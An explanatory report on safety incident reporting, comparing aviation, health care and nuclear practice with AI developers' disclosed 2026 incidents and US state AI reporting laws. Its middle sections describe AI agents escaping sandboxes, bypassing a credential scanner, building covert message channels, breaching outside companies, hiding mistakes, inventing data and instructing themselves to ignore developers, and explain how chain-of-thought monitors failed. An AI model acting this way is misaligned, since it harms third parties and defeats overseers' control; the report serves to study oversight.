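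In health care, there is little evidence on whether reporting makes patients safer. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) began their review, *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?*, by observing that little was known about the effectiveness of these systems, despite their cost. Researchers often count the reports instead. *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Guidelines Implemented by Health Care Professionals*, a review of 13 articles on specialised care units, treats improved reporting as the positive outcome in nine. An increase in reports does not show that patients are safer, though it is a reasonable goal for a reporting system.

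A randomised trial could separate the effect of reporting from the effects of other changes. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a randomised trial on 20 nursing units at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Nurses in one group choose a kind of medication event to focus on, report those events and help design the remedy, while the other group uses the hospital's usual reporting system. Both groups report incidents, so the trial can show whether the new method works better than the usual one, but not whether reporting is better than no reporting.

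When accidents are rare, even a large benefit from reporting would be hard to detect. With both controls working, the invented AI company should expect 0.025 escapes a year, so 20 such companies should expect five in total over ten years. If reporting halved the rate, they should expect two or three. But they would have about a 12 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer even if reporting had no effect. The lack of proof that reporting prevents catastrophes is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't. The case for reporting has to rest mainly on whether it finds real weaknesses and leads to strong repairs, which an organisation can measure much sooner.

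### More danger or more candour?

The number of reports is the number of reportable events multiplied by the share that people report. If only the number of reports is known, the other two quantities can be almost anything.

| Invented company | Reportable events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Second year, if it became safer and more candid | 30 | 50% | 15 |
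| Second year, if it became more dangerous | 60 | 25% | 15 |

Reports rise by half in both versions of the second year, but the number of events at the company falls by a quarter in one version and rises by half in the other.

Reporting rates in the hospital studies ranged from 1.6 to 103 reports per 1,000 patient-days, with an average of 28. Differences in safety alone are unlikely to explain a more than 60-fold gap. Different definitions and types of ward probably explain some of it, and Goekcimen and colleagues note that a higher rate can reflect a better reporting culture.

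Denmark is a clearer example. In 2001 its parliament made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and other aviation staff, and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, received nearly a thousand reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Greater danger in Danish airspace surely does not explain an increase that large. But because the duty to report and the protection were introduced together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

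A fall in reports is equally ambiguous. When Australia's offshore safety regulator published figures showing a year with no deaths and a lower rate of injuries and dangerous occurrences, trade unions questioned them. A union spokesperson told Energy News Bulletin that many contract workers never raised safety concerns for fear of reprisal. The unions had a dispute with the industry, and their claim does not prove that the figures were wrong, but a regulator could not refute it from the reports alone.

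To tell whether a change in the number of reports reflects a change in danger or in candour, an organisation needs a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. The AI company could compare staff reports with the network equipment's traffic records. It could also plant a few harmless faults, such as an alarm that stays silent in a drill, and see how many its staff report. If they report eight out of ten one year and four out of ten the next, a fall in ordinary reports probably means that more faults are going unreported.

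### Three hundred near misses to one serious injury

People who promote near-miss reporting often claim that 300 near misses occur for every serious injury, a figure that nobody can now check. It comes from Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company, who published it in *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents to the same person, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. He counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation authority as major, so many were far from fatal. The safety engineer Fred Manuele and other critics could not find the records behind his figures.

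The ratio matters because of the long-standing assumption that only chance separates a near miss from an accident. The National Academy of Engineering cites Heinrich for this assumption. If it is true, near misses and accidents have the same causes, and an organisation that removes the causes of near misses will prevent injuries in proportion. This is plausible for a narrow class of events. A worker who slips on an oily floor may get up unhurt or break a hip, and cleaning the floor prevents both.

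However, Process Improvement Institute's *Get Near Misses Reported*, a consultancy's guide for chemical plants, warns that the ratio of near misses to accidents depends heavily on what counts as a near miss and on the type of loss. It gives about 100 near misses and 9,900 errors or failure conditions for each accident, but estimates that product quality failures often involve nearer 100 errors per accident.

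The invented network block shows how unstable the ratio of near misses to escapes can be. Agents make 50 attempts a year to get out, whether or not the block works. If every failed attempt counts as a near miss, there are about 2,000 near misses per escape while both controls work, but only 19 once the block has failed. If only attempts that get past the block count, the ratio is 19 to one in both cases. Under the first definition, a manager who assumed a fixed ratio would conclude from the usual 50 attempts that the risk had not changed, when it had risen a hundredfold.

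Everyday injuries and rare disasters also tend to have different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with fuel, leading to an explosion that killed 15 people. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they do not prevent that kind of failure. Meland's *Safe behaviour programme* (2019), a history of one of Statoil's offshore fields, describes the opposite pattern. By 2002 the Norwegian oil company had reduced serious incidents without a matching fall in serious personal injuries.

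Heinrich's ratio is therefore not a sound basis for predicting catastrophes. An AI company that has recorded 299 harmless errors by its agents has no reason to think the next will be a disaster. Nor can it assume that halving those errors would halve the risk of disaster, because a disaster may come through a weakness that none of them involved. To prevent catastrophe, an organisation does better to look for reports that reveal a missing barrier, even if there are few, than to reduce the total number of errors.

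### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly after controllers cleared them to approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

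The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers have used its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

A report goes through these steps:

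1. The reporter describes what happened on a form and sends it to NASA. A separate section, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Experienced analysts, many of them former pilots or controllers, read the report. They can telephone the reporter with questions, and they warn the FAA and others if the hazard looks urgent.
3. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. Analysts remove names and other details that could identify the people involved.
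4. NASA adds the anonymous version to a public database, where other airlines, manufacturers and researchers can read it.

The system offers two protections. The first is section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, which forbids the FAA to use a report to NASA in enforcement unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The second waives a penalty. If a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and reports it to NASA, and the FAA learns of the mistake from radar, the agency can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot produces the stamped strip.

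The waiver applies only if the pilot filed within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it, and the violation was inadvertent. The violation must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The pilot must also not have been found in violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years.

The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. If a pilot breaks a rule on purpose but commits no crime, the FAA still cannot use the pilot's report as evidence. But if the FAA learns of the violation in another way, the pilot gets no waiver of the penalty.

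Because of these incentives, a pilot who suspects that radar recorded a mistake has a strong reason to file, while one who discovers a puzzling fault that nobody could blame on the crew has less. The database is therefore good for finding kinds of hazard but poor for estimating how common they are. The database has also influenced other fields. The National Academy of Engineering describes how American hospital organisations, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, promoted reporting of close calls after adopting lessons from aviation.

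### When the reporter is the company

NASA can protect a pilot because a report about one flight is still useful without the pilot's name. But when a company must report its own failed safeguard to a regulator, the regulator needs to know which company it is to check the repair, and may be the same body that fines the company. Removing the name may not protect the company much anyway if the industry is small. For example, a report about agents, a network block and a monitor could come from only a few AI developers.

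A company that considers only money will compare the cost of admitting a weakness with the expected cost of hiding it. Suppose admission brings a fine of $1 million, and the regulator catches one in 20 companies that hide a weakness. Hiding is then cheaper on average unless the fine for concealment exceeds $20 million. Harm to the company's reputation after an admission raises that figure. Latent weaknesses are especially easy to hide because they have not caused an accident that would prompt an investigation.

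A regulator can encourage candid reporting by penalising concealment more heavily, raising the chance of discovery, or reducing the penalty for admission. The NRC's inspectors at nuclear plants raise the chance of discovery. The FAA reduces the penalty through its voluntary disclosure programme, which is separate from NASA's system. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA promptly and before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately, and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. Because the airline has identified itself, the FAA can supervise the fix.

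A single reporting programme rarely suits everyone who knows of a problem. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary schemes in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommend combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports from individuals and reports from the public. This makes concealment riskier, because a company that leaves a weakness out of its report cannot be sure that its staff will not report it.

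### Just culture and the charge of negligence

In a "just culture", people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still accountable for recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. James Reason helped to popularise the idea in the 1990s as an alternative both to blaming whoever was closest to the accident and to excusing everyone. Regulation 376/2014 made it part of EU aviation law, protecting staff whose actions were in keeping with their experience and training, but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

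In the invented company, the colleague who entered the wrong group of machines made an honest mistake. Punishing him would teach others to correct such entries without reporting them. A manager who learned that the block did not work and kept citing it in the safety report would deserve no protection. The hard case is an engineer who skipped the required check of the rule because everyone on the team did. A common test is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same. Here one would have, which is a good reason not to single out the engineer. But when deviance has become normal, as it did with NASA's booster joints, everyone passes this test, so responsibility has to move to those who allowed the habit to spread.

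Critics object that immunity shelters negligence. Under the American waiver, a careless pilot can file a form and escape suspension for a mistake that radar would have revealed anyway, so the pilot goes unpunished and the public may learn little from the report. Supporters reply that the waiver excludes accidents, deliberate violations and recent offenders, and that fear of punishment would suppress many reports the FAA could not replace. The value of immunity depends on how many useful reports would disappear without it and how much extra carelessness it encourages. The Danish figures suggest that protection can bring in many reports, but they don't measure carelessness.

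The EU regulation addresses part of the objection by offering less protection. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it. The protection does not apply if radar also revealed the breach. Governments therefore waive fewer penalties in return for information they already have. But the reporter has to guess what the authorities know, so a pilot who is unsure may find the American rule easier to trust.

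Whether discipline is allowed can also depend on what happened. Process Improvement Institute's guide treats accidents and near misses as blame-free but allows discipline for errors and failure conditions that are further from harm. This makes some sense for a company that wants to hear about events and also needs to enforce everyday rules, but it has a perverse result for latent weaknesses. The colleague who wrote the wrong rule would be safe from discipline if an agent had tried to escape and the monitor had stopped it, but could be disciplined if the engineer found the mistake first. A scheme meant to uncover weaknesses early has to protect people who report a faulty condition at least as well as those who report an event.

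## What weaknesses have AI developers found in their own safeguards?

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, found that some test machines it believed were offline were connected to the internet. The fault was almost the same as the dead network block, except that Claude models had already used the connection to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic published the case, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, published several of its own that year. Some of the weaknesses the two companies disclosed had done no known damage, while others were discovered only because of the damage they had done.

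### Graders that saw the reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers run monitors that read it, because a model that is about to cheat on a task will often write that it intends to. These monitors are useful only as long as the model has no incentive to leave such plans out.

Training can create that incentive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader (often another AI model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the model's reasoning shows that it plans to copy the answer, and the grader gives it a low score for this. The model can then score higher either by not copying or by copying without mentioning it in its reasoning. If it learns to hide the copying, it keeps cheating and the monitor has less evidence to detect.

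OpenAI meant to hide the chain of thought (CoT) from the graders it used in reinforcement learning (RL). In spring 2026 it disclosed that some graders had received the CoT during the training of several recent models. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, which saw a draft of the disclosure, OpenAI found the fault when it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training. By then it had released some of the affected models. In one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts.

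To check for damage, OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no clear difference. It also tracked how easily a monitor could use the model's reasoning, and this measure stayed fairly constant through the affected training. It repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately exposed reasoning to graders, mostly in larger amounts than in the released models, and did not see the changes it was checking for.

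Redwood Research concluded that this evidence reduced its concern by about 80 per cent. Some concern remains because the tests could have missed a small effect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3 per cent of the time because their instructions differ slightly, so a 1 per cent effect from seeing the reasoning would go undetected. The review describes a model that mentions a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts and gets a lower score only in those. Over a very long training run, it could learn to leave out such remarks while its other reasoning stayed as readable as before.

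The review estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that training suppressed remarks of this kind. Even if it did, an attempt to do something harmful would probably still be visible in the model's reasoning. But developers would have lost early evidence of the model's aims, and later models trained on its output might also omit such remarks.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. The estimate depends heavily on the scale of the training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood's reviewer found the argument very reasonable for someone who gives the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" for someone who suspects it of cherry-picking evidence. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

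Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases, all of which Anthropic had reported in its system cards and risk reports, which describe a model's abilities and dangers. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to hide the reasoning. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 training samples. A separate error exposed it in about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

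The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8 per cent were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have caught the smaller error only about 1 time in 100. It also works only if the reader knows that graders should not see the reasoning, and Redwood suspects that Anthropic may not have made this clear to its staff.

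Nobody has shown that these faults caused a monitor to miss anything. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he attributes this mainly to other features of their training. Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its safety arguments at the time, so the error weakened a backup more than a main safeguard. Later in the year the chain of thought became more important, as both companies used it to investigate what their agents had done, but it was also becoming less informative for other reasons. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found in tests of its new model GPT-6 Astra a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about misbehaviour.

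### A persistent model under close watch

In another case, a backup mostly worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company's tests before use had not revealed how the model would behave. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it.

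In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and then published the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. In another exercise, the model deliberately got past a scanner that was blocking its use of a credential.

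Only a limited group of staff was using the model, under monitoring, so OpenAI noticed these actions and paused access. It built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions and can halt them. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

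OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and added that it had seen no serious circumvention from this model since it restored access several weeks earlier. The same day, its staff discovered that other OpenAI agents had probably broken into another company.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had been taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. OpenAI had assumed that the agents could reach neither the internet nor one another. Their sandboxes had no direct connection, and they could obtain software only through a shared server inside the company. But the server could reach the internet, and the agents could write to it, so it gave them a way to get online and leave messages for one another.

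OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August 2026. They describe the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message for other agents on the server, and others soon found it and added their own |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server; around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
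| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm; on-call staff traced it to agents taking the test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | After a second alarm, staff took the server offline, blocked the known routes and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents found a new route to the internet and built a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
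| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A third alarm led OpenAI to stop the test, find the connection and inform Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |

The breach began 46 days after agents first got online and 14 days after the first alarm. Effects outside OpenAI had already begun on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated training run wrote to Hugging Face using credentials that its users had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July breach.

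The leaders who handled the July response did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, although the internal team had seen the board in use in May and the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. Without that knowledge, the leaders repaired a damaged server. Their staff removed a shared credential from new work and blocked the vulnerable paths. These measures would have been sensible against an ordinary intruder, but they did not address the agents' tendency to look for another way out. The agents found one the day after the tests resumed.

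OpenAI reported the flaw in the server's software much more quickly, telling the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, a day after it began the investigation. The security industry has long-established practices for reporting a software flaw to the company that can fix it, but there was no equally familiar way to report strange behaviour by an agent. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

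OpenAI had not applied several other safeguards that could have limited the harm. In later experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left these out to measure the models' full capabilities. That reason applies less well to a monitor that only reads the chain of thought, since reading need not interfere with a test. OpenAI ran such monitors on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these tests.

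If someone with the authority to stop the tests had learned of the sighting in May, they might have had those monitors switched on. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because during the investigation the company had made its monitor better at recognising exactly this kind of behaviour.

Earlier escalation might also have changed the agents themselves. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the breach while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Serious unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to that model. Closing the route in May would have removed at least one opportunity for the model to learn to communicate this way.

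A repair in May might not have prevented the breach, because the agents used a different, previously unknown flaw in July and might have found it anyway. Better-informed leaders might not have acted differently either. The on-call staff of 27 June knew about the message board and still let the test continue. The team in May may have seen many other oddities that led nowhere, and nobody can reconstruct how this one would have looked among them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but used "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

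OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, use tools in training or testing. It is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

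Publishing all this had consequences for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week the report appeared. Outsiders have also questioned how much OpenAI let others see. It gave information to METR, which evaluates AI models, and to Redwood Research for a separate investigation. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that the information covered a single week of the agents' activity. If so, the investigators could not have examined the warning signs of May and June themselves.

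### Anthropic's connected test machines

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. An outside partner, Irregular, had built tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but some of the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

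On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began reading records of 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. In the most serious, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

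On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic sent the notices three days after it identified the incidents, but more than three months after at least one of them could have happened.

In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set that their first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The weakness had therefore existed in some tests for at least six months before anyone noticed. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and described a much wider search of about 481 million records, which found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse.

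The engineer in the invented case would have had a monitor as a backup, at least in theory, but Anthropic had no working equivalent during these runs. It names several checks that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the records in real time and reading them more thoroughly afterwards. The controls in its public products would have blocked the behaviour, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, had switched its controls off for the tests.

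The remaining protection was the model's own restraint, and the false assumption weakened that too. A model told to attack a simulated company, and told that nothing it can reach is real, has less reason to stop when it encounters a real company. This resembles a common-cause failure, because one mistaken belief about the network undermined both the isolation and the model's judgement.

Later experiments showed that the belief was only part of the explanation. One internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Mythos 5, which had published the harmful software, kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of that episode with stronger signs that the environment was real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

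These results led Anthropic to revise its first account. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude appeared to believe it was in an exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

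Anthropic attributes the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Disclosing quickly was probably still right, because the affected organisations needed to know that someone had broken in and which systems to repair. The July notice told them this six weeks before there was an explanation of why the model acted as it did. Readers who wanted to know how safe the models were had more reason to wait, because the first explanation was more reassuring than the second.

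The company also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Those that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. The layers were not independent in this case, so a developer that counts such a monitor as a second layer should test how it performs when the model is wrong about its situation.

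Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, expanded monitoring and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual controls. METR has agreed to investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

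### The wiki

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, discovered a case that OpenAI had not published. They found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

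As at Hugging Face, the agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI did not intend them to have, but this one was on someone else's public site. Blumenthal writes that the agents used it for weeks and that, according to the researchers, OpenAI appears to have known about it by June and to have taken steps to cut off access.

If that is correct, OpenAI found a hole in its containment, closed it and told nobody outside the company for more than two months. It would also have had another warning before the July breach, one harder to mistake for a problem with a single server. But the claim is based on outsiders' interpretation of the evidence, and even if one team did cut off access on that date, OpenAI's leaders may not have known about the problem then.

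A critic of OpenAI told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered such events. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for reporting them, and published it on 16 September with six further cases.

### Six more cases

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe a mixed collection. Three of the cases involved outside services:

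- On two occasions, in October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded task material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- A group of agents put a workbook on public sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.
- A model searched public code for credentials that people had exposed by accident. When it still could not get the company earnings data it needed, it invented some.

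The other three concerned behaviour within OpenAI's own systems. Models in separate training exercises had exchanged answers through the same kind of internal server that the agents used in May. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models had tried to hide mistakes and had made up missing historical data. An unreleased model related to Astra had left instructions for itself, including to ignore messages from its developer, in the summaries it used to continue long tasks. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

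Some controls rested on the false assumption that a model would follow an instruction to stay within local files, but an instruction alone cannot keep it there. The summaries in which a model told itself to ignore developers' messages are more troubling for anyone designing a backup, because those messages are one way to correct a model that has gone wrong. Such summaries weaken that control before anyone tries to use it.

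Nearly eleven months passed between the first upload and its disclosure. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the incidents happened because the company lacked sufficient controls to catch them and its models had improved faster than it expected. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI also set deadlines for publication.

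### Which of these had a backup?

The cases are easier to compare by the protection that remained than by the harm they did.

| Case | What remained when the safeguard proved faulty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graders that saw the reasoning (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Other safety tests, and reasoning that probably still revealed harmful actions | Latent weakness with no known demand |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Limited use under monitoring | Backup covered most of it, though one set of results became public |
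| OpenAI agents' messages and internet access, May to early July | Security alarms, which worked, and staff who could stop the tests | Containment failed; staff detected part of the problem but did not end it |
| Hugging Face breach | A security alarm, but only six days after the main intrusion ended | Failed outright |
| Anthropic's connected test machines | Only the models' own restraint | Failed outright |
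| The wiki | Possibly staff who cut off access in June | Failed outright |
| OpenAI's six cases of 16 September | Varied | Three involved outside services; the other three stayed within OpenAI's systems |

Only the first two rows clearly describe weaknesses that a backup covered, and the first is uncertain. No known harm followed from the exposed reasoning, but Redwood thought the models were not yet capable enough for their misalignment to pose a catastrophic risk directly. Unlike a well-designed backup, that protection depends on the models being weak, so it will shrink as they improve.

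The third row shows how much the date of a classification matters. On 27 June, the alarm had worked and OpenAI's staff could stop the test at any time, so they could reasonably have called the problem a containment fault with a backup in place. Two weeks later, the same tendency in the agents, combined with a flaw nobody had known about, led to the breach. The first estimate at Davis-Besse also counted only the faults that people had found by then.

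Three of the cases in OpenAI's September disclosure stayed inside the company, but this does not prove a backup stopped them, because the models may not have tried to go further.

Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often safeguards fail or which developer has worse safeguards, because they consist of what two companies chose to publish and what outsiders happened to find. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported while testing Mythos 5. Other developers may have had fewer failures or looked less hard. Anthropic found its connected machines only because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement.

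There are signs that more cases exist. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". US Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that it had not answered his question about how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container.

Weaknesses that a backup covered are probably the most underrepresented among known cases. An outsider can find 17,000 posts on a public wiki, and a company that suffers a break-in may trace the intruder, but only the developer can see that a grader had access to text it should not have had. When Redwood criticised Anthropic for that mistake, it praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. Redwood learned that OpenAI had made the same mistake only when OpenAI scanned its own training and published the result.

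## What must AI developers report today?

Probably no law required OpenAI to reveal that its graders had read its models' reasoning. Three American states and the European Union have laws on reporting AI incidents, but most of the duties apply only when somebody is harmed or a model does something alarming. They usually don't cover a safeguard that merely stopped working.

This section applies each rule to the same hypothetical case. In its safety report for a new model, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) cites two monitors as safeguards. Each monitor reads the model's traffic, which consists of users' requests and the model's answers and actions, and blocks anything dangerous. After release, a software update switches off the first monitor for a tenth of the traffic, and nobody notices for six weeks. The second monitor keeps working throughout.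 The company repairs the fault on the day it finds it and knows of no harm, but its only evidence about the affected traffic comes from the second monitor.

Suppose each monitor misses 1 dangerous request in 20, and they fail independently. With both working, 1 dangerous request in 400 gets through, or 0.25 per cent. During the six weeks, 1 in 20 gets through on the affected tenth of the traffic. With the backup in place, the overall share stays low, at about 0.73 per cent, but that is nearly three times the usual share.

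### Three state laws, one definition

California's law has applied since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

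- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

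A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

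The constant case meets none of these conditions. The first three require harm, and the fourth requires a model that deceives its developer, whereas here an ordinary update switched off the monitor. Even if both monitors had been off for all the traffic, the company would have had nothing to report as long as no harm or deception followed. By contrast, the operator of an American nuclear plant must report the loss of a whole safety function even if that function was never needed.

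According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add little for such a case. The reporting deadlines and the recipients of the reports differ.

| Law | In force | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
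| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

The Illinois recipients and deadline come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because the largest developers operate in all three states. From 2027, these developers will therefore have three days to report an incident instead of 15, but they won't have to report any additional kinds of incident.

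A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident also leaves out the time before anyone noticed. In the constant case that was six weeks. It can be longer with a real incident: one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company took 72 days to detect it, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

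California requires the report to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so the public cannot obtain them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

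Even the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, may not have met the definition. Arnold and Llerena, who analysed the breach in July 2026, rule out the three categories that require serious harm. They divide the fourth into three elements and find it uncertain whether the breach met each one.

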